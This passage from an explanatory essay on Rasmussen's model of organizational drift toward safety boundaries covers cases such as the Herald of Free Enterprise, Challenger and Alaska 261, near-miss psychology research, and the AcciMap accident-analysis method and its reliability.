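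Staff in a full hospital also have reasons to hide what little room they have. Cook and Rasmussen describe nurses overstating how sick their patients are to get more staff, and departments claiming that an empty bed is still being cleaned. A doctor may leave a patient who is ready for discharge in an intensive care bed until the doctor needs that bed for the next operation. Each of these tactics helps one department, but they also keep the hospital full and make it harder for anyone to know how many beds are really available.

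In another case, staff anaesthetized a patient on the assumption that an intensive care bed would be free by the end of the operation. The patient due to leave that bed then got worse, and the team cancelled the operation after the anaesthetic had started. Beginning surgery before a bed was available had become routine. Migration predicts this kind of change, because starting early keeps expensive operating rooms busy and a bed presumably becomes free in time on most days.

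In Cook and Rasmussen's account, going solid makes the movements of the operating point much larger but does not directly cause accidents. A hospital is most likely to go solid when it is already near its marginal boundary, so one large movement may take it past the safety boundary. Yet it has a financial reason to stay full, because it can spread the fixed costs of buildings and equipment over more patients. The cost gradient therefore moves a hospital toward the safety boundary and also removes the spare beds that kept its movements small.

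The authors worried that information technology would do this too, because it ties departments more closely together. They cite some bar-code systems for giving out medication that limited how far staff could adjust to local conditions. They acknowledge that researchers had produced few results on any of this. Their paper offers a model and some well-chosen cases, but it does not measure how far a hospital's operating point moves when the hospital fills up.

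### A toy model

A small calculation can illustrate how pressure, distance and fluctuation interact. Rasmussen published no such formula, and the numbers are invented.

In a hypothetical example, practice starts 30 units from the safety boundary. Each week, the cost and effort gradients move it 0.5 units closer and a counter gradient moves it 0.2 units back, for a net movement of 0.3 units toward the boundary. Practice also fluctuates randomly each week with a standard deviation of 2 units, so the fluctuation is at most 2 units in either direction in about two thirds of weeks.

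On average, practice reaches the boundary after 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100 weeks, but the times vary widely. Mathematicians call this process Brownian motion with drift. The standard deviation of the arrival time is the square root of *ds*²/*v*³, where *d* is the distance, *v* is the net movement and *s* is the fluctuation. Here that is about 67 weeks. Almost a quarter of organizations with these numbers would cross the boundary within the first year, while about 8% would still be inside it after 200 weeks. In any single week, practice is nearly as likely to move away from the boundary as toward it, because the fluctuation is much larger than the net movement.

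If managers raise the counter gradient to 0.6, the net movement becomes 0.1 units a week away from the boundary. An organization may still cross through bad luck, most likely early on, before it has moved far away. The chance that it ever crosses is exp(−2*vd*/*s*²), where *v* is now the weekly movement away from the boundary. Here that is exp(−2 × 0.1 × 30/4), or about 22%.

| Starting distance | Weekly fluctuation | Chance of ever crossing |
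|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 22% |
| 30 | 4 | 69% |
| 30 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 15 | 2 | 47% |
| 60 | 2 | 5% |

Doubling the fluctuation, which is roughly what happens when a hospital goes solid, raises the chance from 22% to 69%. Because the formula squares the fluctuation, halving it reduces the risk as much as starting four times as far away. The pressures are the same in every row of the table, so managers who look only at pressure would miss the difference. These results agree with Cook and Rasmussen's claim that an organization near the boundary can be fairly safe if it moves in small steps. They noted that almost nobody was working on making the movements smaller.

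The 22% is too optimistic in one respect, because it applies only if a successful organization can keep moving away from the boundary forever. In reality, it would run out of money or staff. If costs and workload stop it from ever getting more than 60 units away, then in this model it will eventually cross the safety boundary, even though the average pressure is in the safe direction. The average wait is about 54 years with a fluctuation of 2, and a little over four years with a fluctuation of 4.

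The model also simplifies in other ways. Its pressures are constant, whereas real ones rise in a recession and fall after a disaster. Its boundary is fixed, although another department's decisions can move a real one. It has no marginal boundary, so it leaves out people noticing a near miss and pulling back. Every crossing in the model is final, but real organizations often work beyond the boundary for some time before the conditions for an accident are all present. No one has found a way to measure "units from the boundary" for an organization as a whole, so the percentages are useful only for comparing rows of the table.

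### Simulations with feedback

System dynamics is a way to simulate how quantities in an organization influence one another over time, including through feedback. For example, fewer accidents may lead to looser limits, which may then lead to more accidents. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* (Morrison and Wears, 2017) applies this method to Rasmussen's theory, simulating an organization under pressure to improve its performance. The boundary of acceptable performance moves in this simulation, whereas the toy model keeps it fixed. The organization can then start taking chances with the margin and reach a very high risk of catastrophic failure.

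Morrison and Wears ran the simulation in a variety of scenarios, and it reproduced the behaviour that Rasmussen and others had described. This is a useful check on the theory, since an explanation in words can easily contain steps that don't follow from each other. The forces Rasmussen named are enough to produce the movement he described, but because the modellers put those forces in, the result doesn't show that refineries or hospitals are subject to them at those strengths.

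*Supplement S1* documents a separate system dynamics model that helps explain how practice moves toward the safety boundary. The model was built for a paper on how operators and regulators fall into a "confidence trap". It has five feedback loops, 30 equations and 43 parameters, and it simulates a technology, such as a type of aircraft or chemical plant, over its lifetime.

Ordinary failures are frequent at first. People learn from them and write better safety standards, so failures become rarer. As a result, the regulator perceives less risk, trusts the operator more and lets it keep a smaller reserve of protection against disasters. The industry also revises its standards less often, even though the technology and its uses keep changing, so the standards gradually become less relevant. Meanwhile, the operator continues to trade safety for productivity.

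The equation for this last process resembles Rasmussen's cost gradient. In each period, the operator loses a fraction of its current safety level equal to the percentage by which productivity falls short of its target, divided by a delay. If productivity is 10% below target and the delay is 20 months, the operator loses 0.5% of its current safety level each month. These values, like those below, are only examples. The loss stops only when productivity reaches its target.

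Industry standards pull in the other direction, at a speed that depends on how far the operator is below them and on a second delay. If that delay is also 20 months, the two effects balance and practice settles about 9% below the standard. In this model, moderate pressure on an operator therefore does not necessarily lead to a disaster as long as the standards remain good.

A disaster occurs when its likelihood exceeds the reserve of protection. The standards and the operator's practice are each scored on a scale where 1 is perfect safety, and the likelihood follows, after a delay, the gap between 1 and the product of the two scores. If the standards score 0.95, the operator settles at about 0.86 and the gap is about 0.18. If the standards decay to 0.85, the operator's score falls too, and the gap grows to about 0.34. A reserve of 0.4 would still cover that gap, but if a trusting regulator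 has let the reserve shrink to 0.3, a disaster occurs. The smaller reserve would have been enough under the original standards.

After a disaster, perceived risk rises and the industry re-evaluates its practices, which makes operations safer again. Whistleblowers can have the same effect without anyone being hurt, if they cause enough public outcry.

Rasmussen's diagram shows practice moving toward a boundary. In the *Confidence Trap* simulation, the protection also shrinks, and people who never touch the equipment decide how fast. The operator in the example is never more than about 9% below the industry standard. An inspector who compared its practice only with that standard would find much the same shortfall just before the disaster as many years earlier.

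## Why does the movement go unnoticed until an accident?

The inspector in that simulation would see nothing wrong because the standard was getting worse along with the practice. Rasmussen's own explanation of why migration goes unnoticed starts with defence in depth. When several barriers protect against the same accident, breaking one has no immediate visible effect.

*Rasmussen and practical drift*, a set of course notes on safety, uses fire doors to show how staff get round barriers. The doors are heavy and slow people down, so someone props them open. They are then useless against a fire, but on a day without a fire the building works slightly better.

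An invented example shows how well this can hide a loss of protection. Suppose a dangerous fault arises once a day at a plant, and three people check for it in turn, each missing one fault in a hundred. The first checker finds a fault nearly every day. The second finds one about every 100 days, because only one fault in a hundred gets that far. The third finds one about every 27 years, so a person could do the third check for most of a career and never catch a fault. If that person stops checking, no one at the plant will see any effect until a fault gets past the other two checks, which takes about 27 years on average.

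Suppose the second checker, who works in another department and is short of time, considers stopping too. Believing that the third check still exists, this person expects that stopping would lead to an accident about once in 27 years, but the true figure is about once in 100 days. Rasmussen writes that the safe limit for one person depends on which defences other people have already violated. He concludes that under steady cost pressure the defences are "likely to degenerate systematically through time".

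The last barriers before an accident are the easiest to lose without noticing, because the fewest faults reach them. If the first checker stopped checking, by contrast, the second would start finding a fault almost every day, and anyone who kept count would notice.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On the evening of 6 March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the vehicle deck, and the ship capsized about four minutes after passing the harbour's outer wall. *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), a UK government summary, puts the death toll at 193. The formal investigation's report in September 1987 confirmed 188 deaths.

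The assistant boatswain, whose job was to close the doors, had gone to his cabin for a break after cleaning the car deck, and he slept through the call to stations. The first officer had to make sure the doors were shut, but he also had to be on the bridge for departure, so he probably left the deck early, expecting the assistant boatswain to arrive. The boatswain was probably the last person on the deck. He later said he had not closed the doors because it was not his duty. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no light to show their position, so he assumed they were closed.

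An investigator could stop there and blame the crew, but Rasmussen's chart links the accident to the many decisions behind it. Facts that emerged afterwards show what each decision was meant to achieve and what protection it removed.

| Decision | What it achieved | What it took away |
|---|---|---|
| The owners ordered ships with an undivided vehicle deck | Fast loading on a competitive route | Walls that would have held back floodwater |
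| Managers moved the ship to the Zeebrugge route | A ship for that service | A berth designed for this type of ship |
| The crew filled the ballast tanks in the bow | A vehicle deck low enough for Zeebrugge's ramp | Some of the doors' height above the water |
| Managers turned down requests for a door indicator | A saving on equipment | The captain's only way to check the doors from the wheelhouse |
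| The first officer's duties overlapped at departure | A prompt start | A second person at the doors |
| The captain accelerated to almost 19 knots | A faster crossing | A bow wave low enough to stay below the door opening |

Most of these decisions did no harm without the others. A low bow hardly matters when the doors are shut, and a crew that reliably shuts them hardly needs an indicator. In October 1983 a sister ship even sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, also because the assistant boatswain had fallen asleep, and arrived safely. People in the company could therefore learn from experience that each departure from good practice was survivable, without having tried them all together.

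Rasmussen thought that an analyst could easily see such a combination afterwards, but that the people making the decisions very likely could not. This is persuasive for truck companies and harbour designers, but less so for the ferry company's managers, who had received warnings. Captains had reported waves breaking high on the bow doors and had asked for indicators. Managers did little about the waves because they thought a captain with a really important problem would come and bang on the desk. They considered it frivolous to buy indicators to show whether employees had done their jobs. Mr Justice Sheen, who led the formal investigation, found a "disease of sloppiness" throughout the company. His verdict is harsher than Rasmussen's account of people doing their normal work under pressure, and the rejected requests give it some support.

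The crew also had almost no time to discover the mistake. A ship moving fast in shallow water sits lower and pushes up a higher bow wave. Tests after the accident showed that at about 18 knots the wave was high enough to engulf the doors. At a lower speed and in deeper water, people on the car deck would probably have had time to notice the open doors and close them.

Rasmussen argues that safety depends on this chance of recovery as well as on the distance from the boundary. People tend to use up any extra margin, so designers who widen the margin but make the loss of control more abrupt may leave a system more dangerous than before.

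### "Waiting for its release"

Investigators often conclude that an accident was waiting for its release, and Rasmussen takes the phrase seriously. It fits his view that if one trigger is prevented, another will very likely follow. If the assistant boatswain had stayed awake that evening, the ship would still have been vulnerable to another lapse.

Suppose a ferry with the *Herald*'s weaknesses makes five sailings a day. Its crew leaves the doors open once in 5,000 sailings because somebody is asleep, and once in 5,000 for all other reasons combined. If every such sailing ended in a capsize, the ship would last 500 days on average. If nobody ever slept on duty, it would last 1,000. These figures are made up, but removing one of several triggers postpones the accident in the same way whatever the figures are.

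The same arithmetic shows a limit to Rasmussen's claim. An indicator light that the captain notices 99 times out of 100 would stretch the 500 days to about 137 years, because it works no matter why the doors are open. If the crew came to rely on the light and left the doors open ten times as often, the ship would still go almost 14 years before an accident. So an extra safety measure can do far more than delay an accident, provided it acts on a condition that many triggers share. Ferry designers added door indicators after Zeebrugge. In 1990, international rules also raised the minimum freeboard (roughly the height of the deck above the water) for new ferries of this type from 76 to 125 centimetres.

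Companies often respond to an incident less usefully, by adding a check against its trigger. *Rasmussen and practical drift* describes procedures that become too long and complicated because each investigation adds another item, often with no explanation to staff. Staff then have more checks to do and are less sure which ones matter, so a company that treats every trigger as a root cause may give them new reasons to take shortcuts.

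### When people can see the deviation

In Rasmussen's explanation, the loss of protection is hidden, but NASA engineers were measuring it before the space shuttle *Challenger* was destroyed in 1986. Hot gas was damaging the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. The design did not allow for any such damage, but engineers found it on 14 of the 24 previous flights. None of it had led to an accident, so people came to feel it was not dangerous, and managers formally waived the requirement. The seals failed completely on *Challenger*'s launch day, which was unusually cold.

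The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's records and culture, and in her 1996 account she called the process the normalization of deviance. People at NASA became so used to the damage that they no longer considered it deviant, although it far exceeded the agency's own safety rules. In Rasmussen's model, people move toward a boundary without seeing how close they are, whereas the engineers Vaughan studied had the evidence but changed their shared judgement of what it meant. Pressure to launch was part of the background, but Vaughan's explanation does not assume that anyone knowingly traded safety for the schedule.

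Better measurements would help Rasmussen's second checker, who doesn't know that the third check is gone, but they would not have been enough at NASA, where people had the measurements and explained them away. NASA apparently repeated the pattern before losing the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on earlier flights too, and the agency treated it as a maintenance problem instead of a danger to the flight.

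People can also tolerate a practice they still regard as a violation. René Amalberti, a French physician who studied safety in aviation and medicine, described how this tolerance becomes stable. Staff follow the rules at first, then start to break them because of pressure to produce and personal benefits such as finishing early. Supervisors who know about the violations let them continue because the work now depends on them. Colleagues and managers then settle on an informal limit. Traffic often works this way. On a road with a 110 km/h limit, most drivers may do 120, and the police may stop only those above 130.

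In Amalberti's account, practice can stay outside the rules but inside the safety boundary for years, even though Rasmussen's gradients should keep pushing it outward. The greater danger then comes from the few people who go well past the informal limit, or from a change that makes the tolerated practice unsafe. Amalberti also argued that in "ultra-safe" industries, with less than one fatal accident per ten million operations, more rules and incident reports no longer improve safety much. If so, responding to tolerated violations with stricter rules may mostly lead to more of them.

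Health care seems to have many practices of this kind. Banja (2010), in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*, argues that many serious medical errors result from violations of recognized standards, and that even flagrant violations can persist for years. Some violations are even popular. In 2012, the captain of the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* left the standard course to pass close to the Italian island of Giglio and salute its inhabitants. The ship hit rocks, and 32 people died. Such salutes were common, and the island's mayor had thanked another of the company's captains for one. A criminal complaint accused the company's directors of promoting the salutes as marketing.

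### When groups drift apart

In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. The fighter pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters. The helicopter crews had made an operational error, the electronic system for recognizing friendly aircraft had partly failed, and communication with the controllers on a nearby radar aircraft was poor.

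Scott Snook, a former military engineer turned organizational theorist, explained the accident as the result of practical drift, the "slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". A group finds a way of working that suits its own task. Because nothing goes wrong, the group keeps using it and comes to see it as legitimate. *Disaster Incubation*, an online essay on theories of disaster, stresses that these practices are efficient for the group but conflict with the standards everyone is meant to share.

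Suppose one hospital ward starts writing drug doses per day while another still writes them per hour. Each ward can work safely for years, and someone who studied either ward alone would find nothing dangerous. A patient can be harmed when they move from one ward to the other and the nurses there assume that the previous ward followed the hospital's written standard.

At Zeebrugge, by contrast, the separate decisions all reduced the same physical protection against flooding. Snook's groups can become dangerous to each other without reducing any shared margin, because each expects the others to follow rules that all of them have adapted. Snook's account also depends less on competition, since the forces over Iraq were not competing in a market. It suggests a different reason why the movement goes unnoticed for so long before the accident. On most days the groups hardly need to coordinate,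 so the mismatch between what they expect of each other and what they do has no effect.

Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) is closer to Rasmussen. Dekker also describes scarcity, competition and small steps, but he puts more weight on the organizations that are supposed to restrain a company. One of his main cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board, after a worn screw mechanism in the tail failed. The airline greased the mechanism about every 700 flight hours in 1985 and, after several extensions, about every 2,550 hours by 1996. Each extension lengthened an interval that had worked so far, and the regulator approved the change. An inspector who checked the mechanics' work against the approved schedule could have found that they were following it.

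Rasmussen knew that regulators can weaken, as his map of the shipping industry shows. He and Dekker disagree more about the boundary. Rasmussen hoped that analysts could identify the limits of safe operation and make them visible to the people doing the work. Dekker, drawing on complexity theory, the study of systems whose behaviour comes from many interacting parts, is more doubtful that anyone can mark those limits in advance. He also warns that departures from procedure are about as common before safe outcomes as before accidents, so they are a poor warning sign by themselves.

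### Do lucky escapes make people accept more risk?

In all these accounts, people treat a good outcome as evidence that a practice is safe. Psychologists can test this assumption with near misses, events like the 1983 sailing with open doors that could have ended in disaster but by chance did not.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) first asked students, and NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and rated both clearly higher than the manager who failed. Only luck separated the near miss from the failure, so participants were giving the manager credit for luck.

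The second step tested whether near misses also change what people do. In one experiment, everyone saw the same data on how often failures occurred, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. In a related task, students entered the daily operations of a simulated vehicle, with estimates of wheel damage to consult and payoffs for their results. People who knew about near misses chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish statistically calculated risk from the risk that people feel. The near misses lowered the felt risk, which led to the riskier choices.

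Some reassurance can be reasonable, and the two researchers considered whether it explained their results. Suppose a manager thinks a hazard is equally likely to cause a disaster on 10% or 30% of occasions. The estimated risk is then 20%. After one occasion without a disaster, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence, lowers the estimate to about 19%. After ten it is still between 11% and 12%, and it can never fall below 10%. One occasion without a disaster should therefore change the estimate very little, and even less for someone who already has good failure data, as the participants did. When a near miss leaves physical damage, like the eroded O-rings, the estimate should probably go up.

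The effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* explains the researchers' distinction between a "resilient" near miss, which people credit to good precautions, and a "vulnerable" one, in which they see that they were lucky. Managers who heard about the 1983 sailing could have interpreted it either way, concluding that the ships were robust enough to survive open doors or that a ship might sink the next time a crew member fell asleep.

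*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a summary of later experiments on this by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin. People who interpreted near misses as disasters that did not occur underestimated the danger of later hazards and made riskier decisions, while those who interpreted them as disasters that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern appeared with hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different amounts of real experience. Without prompting, most people see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. According to AIHA, safety professionals are almost the only people who routinely treat near misses as warnings before anything bad has happened.

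Pilots seem to make a similar mistake despite their training. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) reports on a study that found signs of outcome bias in how pilots judge close calls. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome instead of by what the person knew at the time. A pilot who flies into bad weather and lands safely may then remember flying into it as a good decision.

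These experiments mostly tested individuals making a few choices, whereas migration happens in whole organizations over years. Airlines are a harder test because they have staff whose job is to study incidents. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes Peter Madsen's analysis, with Dillon and Tinsley, of data on US carriers from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of serious danger.

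## How do analysts map an accident with the framework?

What people learn from an accident investigation depends on how far the investigators look beyond the people at the scene. Rasmussen and Svedung developed a diagram called the AcciMap to help investigators look further. The diagram places the decisions and conditions behind an accident on the levels of the control hierarchy and links them with arrows.

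Svedung and Rasmussen point out in *Graphic representation of accident scenarios* that engineers had used causal trees and similar charts as important tools for decades. One type, the cause-consequence chart, shows the causes leading into the critical event (the release of the hazard) and the possible outcomes leading out of it. In one example, a drill catches a man's loose clothing, and whether he survives depends on whether the cloth tears, how fast a colleague reacts and whether the safety switch is close by. The chart does not show why the switch was where it was or who decided that. Rasmussen and Svedung kept this kind of chart for the accident itself and added levels above it for the people whose ordinary decisions had created the conditions for the accident.

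### An oil spill in Sweden

On 18 January 1994, a truck and trailer were carrying 30 tons of light fuel oil along main road 29 in southern Sweden. The road is narrow and winding and follows a stream called Mieån. Karlshamn, a town of 28,000 people, took its drinking water from the stream 25 kilometres downstream of the accident.

Heavy snow began at 9:00. A crew salted the road at 9:15, but it was slippery at 10:30, when the driver came upon another truck blocking the way. The driver was going too fast to make a controlled stop, and the trailer slid into the ditch, tipped over and hit a boulder. The impact broke open three of the tank's four sections, and about 15 cubic metres of oil ran along the ditch into a marsh beside the stream.

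The driver made an emergency call 39 minutes later, and the rescue crew arrived at 11:50. By noon the next day they had trapped most of the oil, but some had escaped into the stream, where ice and turbulent water made their barriers useless. Oil reached Karlshamn's water intake four days after the accident. Through good planning and some luck, the town had a suitable lake 2.4 kilometres from the waterworks and enough time to lay pipes to it. It used the lake's water for two months. The oil killed 500 to 600 fish at two fish farms and left the farms' 30 tons of fish tasting of oil. The accident cost nearly 10 million kronor, or about 1.1 million euros.

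### Building the map

Rasmussen and Svedung explain the layout and symbols but give little practical advice. HPOG's *The AcciMap approach*, a guide from an oil and gas industry group, is more detailed. Put together, the two give a procedure that an analyst could apply to the spill like this:

1. Choose the critical event. Here it is the rupture of the tank. Events before it belong to the causes and events after it to the consequences, so the map can cover the rescue as well as the crash.
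2. Fill in the two lowest levels. The bottom one describes the scene, including the narrow road and the boulder. The next one up contains the events and actions, such as the snowfall, the blocked road and the driver's attempt to stop.
3. Work upward from each event to the decisions that shaped it. The first level of decisions is technical and operational management, which includes the truck's schedule and the plan for road maintenance. Above that are the budgets and plans of companies and local government, then regulations, then national policy.
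4. Draw an arrow from each cause to its effect.
5. Test each arrow with two questions. If the first thing had not happened, would the second probably not have happened either? And is the second a direct result of the first, or is a step missing between them?

HPOG says every chain of causes should reach at least the level of the organization. It also advises analysts to write "inadequate training" instead of just "training", so that readers can tell what went wrong, and to leave individuals' names out of the upper levels. Some boxes in Rasmussen and Svedung's own map don't follow the advice about wording. They contain only a word or two, such as "Budget" or "Time", and a reader has to guess what was wrong with the budget.

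The test in the last step is easy to apply near the bottom of the map. Without the boulder, the tank would probably have stayed intact. The test is harder to apply to the maintenance budget. The crew was out with salt 15 minutes after the heavy snow began, so it isn't obvious that more money would have given the driver a better road surface. It is harder still to apply the test to national transport policy. A different policy might have moved some oil onto the railways, but nobody can say whether it would have moved this load.

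Rasmussen and Svedung were less strict about causes than HPOG is. They wanted the map to show everyone who could have changed the course of events by deciding differently from usual, and this mattered more to them than a faithful record of the facts. The upper boxes on their map are therefore best read as places to look for improvements, not as proven causes of the spill.

### What each level could change

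Rasmussen and Svedung do not list recommendations for this accident. The changes in the right-hand column below are inferences from the boxes on their map.

| Level | What the map includes | A change it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Government | National transport policy | Ministers consider the danger to drinking water when they decide how oil should travel |
| Regulators and associations | Rules for dangerous goods, tanks and roads | Regulators require tanks that can survive hitting a boulder |
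| Local government and company management | Road plans and budgets, and competition between haulage companies | Planners pay for a safer road, and hauliers accept the cost of a safer route |
| Technical and operational management | Truck schedules and plans for road maintenance | Schedulers keep oil off this road when forecasters expect snow |
| Events and actions | A blocked road and a truck going too fast | Companies train drivers for snow, and someone warns them of blockages |
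| Equipment and surroundings | A narrow road with boulders beside it | The road authority clears the boulders |

Clearing the boulders would help whenever a vehicle went into the ditch, whoever was driving. About 200 vehicles carrying dangerous goods used this road every day, or some 73,000 a year. If only one such trip in 100,000 ended in the ditch, there would be an accident about every 16 months. An investigator looking for someone to blame could have stopped at the driver's speed and recommended punishing or retraining that one person, which would not have helped other drivers who went into the ditch.

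An analysis that stopped at the driver would also miss that the authorities already knew about the danger. It appeared in land-use plans, rescue plans and the municipality's own risk analysis. In December 1993, only a month before the spill, the county had called for prompt measures to make this stretch of road safer. A month was probably too short to rebuild the road, but the authorities could have asked hauliers to avoid it in snow.

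The map also includes decisions that went well. Karlshamn kept its water because it had a usable lake, enough pumps and pipes, and an effective organization to install them. Another town might have none of these, and an inquiry into the driver's conduct would give it no reason to check whether it does.

HPOG asks analysts to make at least one recommendation for each factor that somebody could change or compensate for, and to name the party responsible. It accepts that those parties may reject some recommendations as impractical or too expensive.

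An AcciMap isn't meant to settle who deserves punishment, though courts may still have to decide that. After the South Korean ferry *Sewol* sank in April 2014, killing over 300 passengers, 399 people faced criminal charges, and 154 of them were in prison by October. In *A systemic analysis of South Korea Sewol ferry accident*, Kee (2017) used an AcciMap and a discussion group of safety experts to work out what should change in the system that had let the ferry sail.

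### Who decides, what they know and where they clash

Fixes drawn from a single accident may suit only that accident. Rasmussen and Svedung therefore advise analysts to map several accidents of one type and merge the results into a generic AcciMap. Their generic map for dangerous goods on Swedish roads includes factors that played no visible part in the oil spill, such as police and customs inspections and how companies separate different cargoes.

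An analyst can then extract an ActorMap, which shows only the people and organizations that make the decisions. The ActorMap for dangerous goods has seven ministries, eight national agencies and eight kinds of company, from road builders to the makers of tanks. Analysts can use it as a list of people to interview, and to see how many of them had some influence on the truck without knowing about it.

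An InfoMap adds arrows showing what these people tell each other. A weak or missing arrow, up or down the hierarchy, is a sign of trouble. Rasmussen and Svedung studied a distribution warehouse that handled dangerous goods. Its customer service staff had collected complaints about wrong deliveries for many years, but nobody had analysed them or passed them on to the workers who packed the orders, so these workers had no way to learn from most of their mistakes.

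The warehouse then started telling each worker about complaints linked to their own deliveries. Over the next eight months, the rate of wrong products fell steadily, although wrong quantities and missing items became more common in busy periods. This was one warehouse with few complaints and no comparison group, so something else may have caused the improvement. The case is still a good example of a gap that an AcciMap could easily miss, because the gap can exist without anything going badly wrong.

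Conflict maps show where the aims of different actors clash, as Rasmussen's map of the shipping industry does for shipowners, insurers and legislators. In the road 29 case, an analyst might draw a conflict between a haulage company competing on price and a county that wanted safer transport. The three companion maps correspond roughly to Rasmussen's questions about controllers. An ActorMap identifies the controllers, an InfoMap helps to establish what they can observe, and a conflict map gives some idea of whether other pressures allow them to commit to safety.

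### Do different analysts draw the same map?

Waterson and colleagues reviewed 26 studies (27 in the published abstract) that had used AcciMaps between 2000 and 2015, in ten fields ranging from public health to outdoor recreation. Fifteen did not say how the researchers had made the map. In the rest, most commonly, one or more authors drew the map and colleagues reviewed it.

The maps had 38 causal factors on average, ranging from 7 to 71. Some of this variation is reasonable, because some researchers wanted an overview and others a minute-by-minute account. But when a paper doesn't explain its procedure, a reader who sees seven factors can't tell whether there was little to find or the analyst stopped early.

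For a 2007 doctoral thesis, Branford asked several people to analyse the same accident independently, using guidelines she had written. Their maps had things in common, but each differed from all the others and from those of AcciMap experts. Some differences had no practical importance, and a better procedure could have removed others. Several affected the map's meaning or its likely recommendations. These were arguably unavoidable, because they came from judgement, interpretation or simple mistakes.

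Branford, Neelam Naikar and Andrew Hopkins later published a standard procedure in *Guidelines for AcciMap analysis* (2009). Analysts who follow it arrange causes by how remote they are from the outcome. Waterson and colleagues count nine guidelines in it and judge them a considerable improvement on what Rasmussen and Svedung had provided.

Researchers often compare the AcciMap with STAMP, a later method by the engineer Nancy Leveson that is also based on control theory. With an AcciMap, an analyst starts from the accident and traces its causes upward. An analyst using STAMP first draws how each controller should direct the level below and get feedback from it, then looks for the control or feedback that failed.

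The extra structure seems to help analysts agree. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four published analyses of the *Sewol* disaster. The two AcciMap analyses shared 38% of their causal factors, and the two STAMP analyses shared 65%. With only one pair of studies for each method, these percentages could depend heavily on who the analysts were. Analyses that used different methods overlapped by as little as 8%, so the choice of method may matter more than the choice of analyst.

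In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) compared practitioners' analyses with an expert analysis. Practitioners using AcciMap or the STAMP procedure for accidents did not match the expert analysis closely enough to satisfy the researchers. The same research programme then tested whether different analysts agree with each other and whether the same analyst gets consistent results when repeating an analysis.

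In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 safety practitioners attended a workshop, practised on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster and then had an hour to build an AcciMap of a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. The researchers gave them a list of 37 causes, so they only had to place each one on a level and draw the links. They repeated the exercise four weeks later.

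| Comparison | Same level for a factor | Same link between factors |
|---|---|---|
| One person, four weeks apart | 76% | 36% |
| Two different people | 57% | 27% |

The percentages show how much of one analysis also appeared in the other. The researchers wanted at least 80%. For the second row, they compared every possible pair of analyses from ten of the more experienced participants. Even people who had the same list of causes mostly disagreed about which caused which. About two thirds of the links a person drew in the second workshop were new.

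Most participants knew little about AcciMaps beforehand, and a real investigator would have more than an hour. But a real investigator also has to find the causes, which leaves more room for disagreement. Different people's analyses were clearly more consistent with STAMP than with AcciMap, but the comparison was not quite even, because participants using STAMP received a finished diagram of the control structure and only 17 causes, and they sorted failures into set categories instead of drawing their own links. When one person repeated an analysis, the two methods were about equally consistent.

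Analysts may also disagree most about organizational factors, where the AcciMap is meant to contribute most. In a 2022 test by Igene, Johnson and Long, described in the same article, three teams mapped one health-care case. They drew 15, 21 and 31 links, and they agreed more about the physical events than about the organizations above them.

Waterson and colleagues suggest that reliability may partly be the wrong standard, because people use AcciMaps to understand an accident, not to find its one root cause. Rasmussen and Svedung called the map a "conversation piece" for discussions with the people who had made the decisions. This defence is fair when a group draws a map to start a discussion, but much weaker when a company bases its spending on the arrows of one analyst, who might have drawn most of them differently a month later.

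Combining several analysts' maps is one remedy, but it can include their false links along with the true ones. A standard list of factors has not solved the problem so far either. Goode and Salmon found in *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap* that their scheme did not yet meet the requirements for reliability and validity.

A more modest step is to write down the reasons for each judgement. In *Lessons learnt from using AcciMaps and the Risk Management Framework*, Waterson and Jenkins base this suggestion on Branford's findings. An analyst who linked the slippery surface of road 29 to the maintenance budget would then have to explain how more money would have helped, and the crew that salted the road at 9:15 could say whether that explanation was right.

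## How well does the framework stand up to evidence and criticism?

Even if analysts agreed on every arrow in an AcciMap, the theory behind the map could still be wrong. Testing the theory means deriving predictions from it and then checking them against an accident that Rasmussen did not use to build it. In 2006, Kim Vicente and Klaus Christoffersen checked seven such predictions against the 700-page report of a public inquiry into contaminated drinking water in Walkerton, a Canadian town of 4,800 people. Seven people died there in May 2000 and about 2,300 became ill.

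### Seven predictions at Walkerton

Leveson, Daouk and colleagues (2003), in *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Safety Engineering*, retell the events from the Walkerton Inquiry's report. Heavy rain between 8 and 12 May carried bacteria, including a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, from farm manure into one of the town's three wells. The utility chlorinated the water, and a daily reading of the remaining chlorine would have shown that the bacteria were overwhelming it. The foreman checked the well between 13 and 15 May but did not take that reading. According to the inquiry's *The Events in Walkerton in May 2000*, this is why the operators did not know that contaminated water was entering the system.

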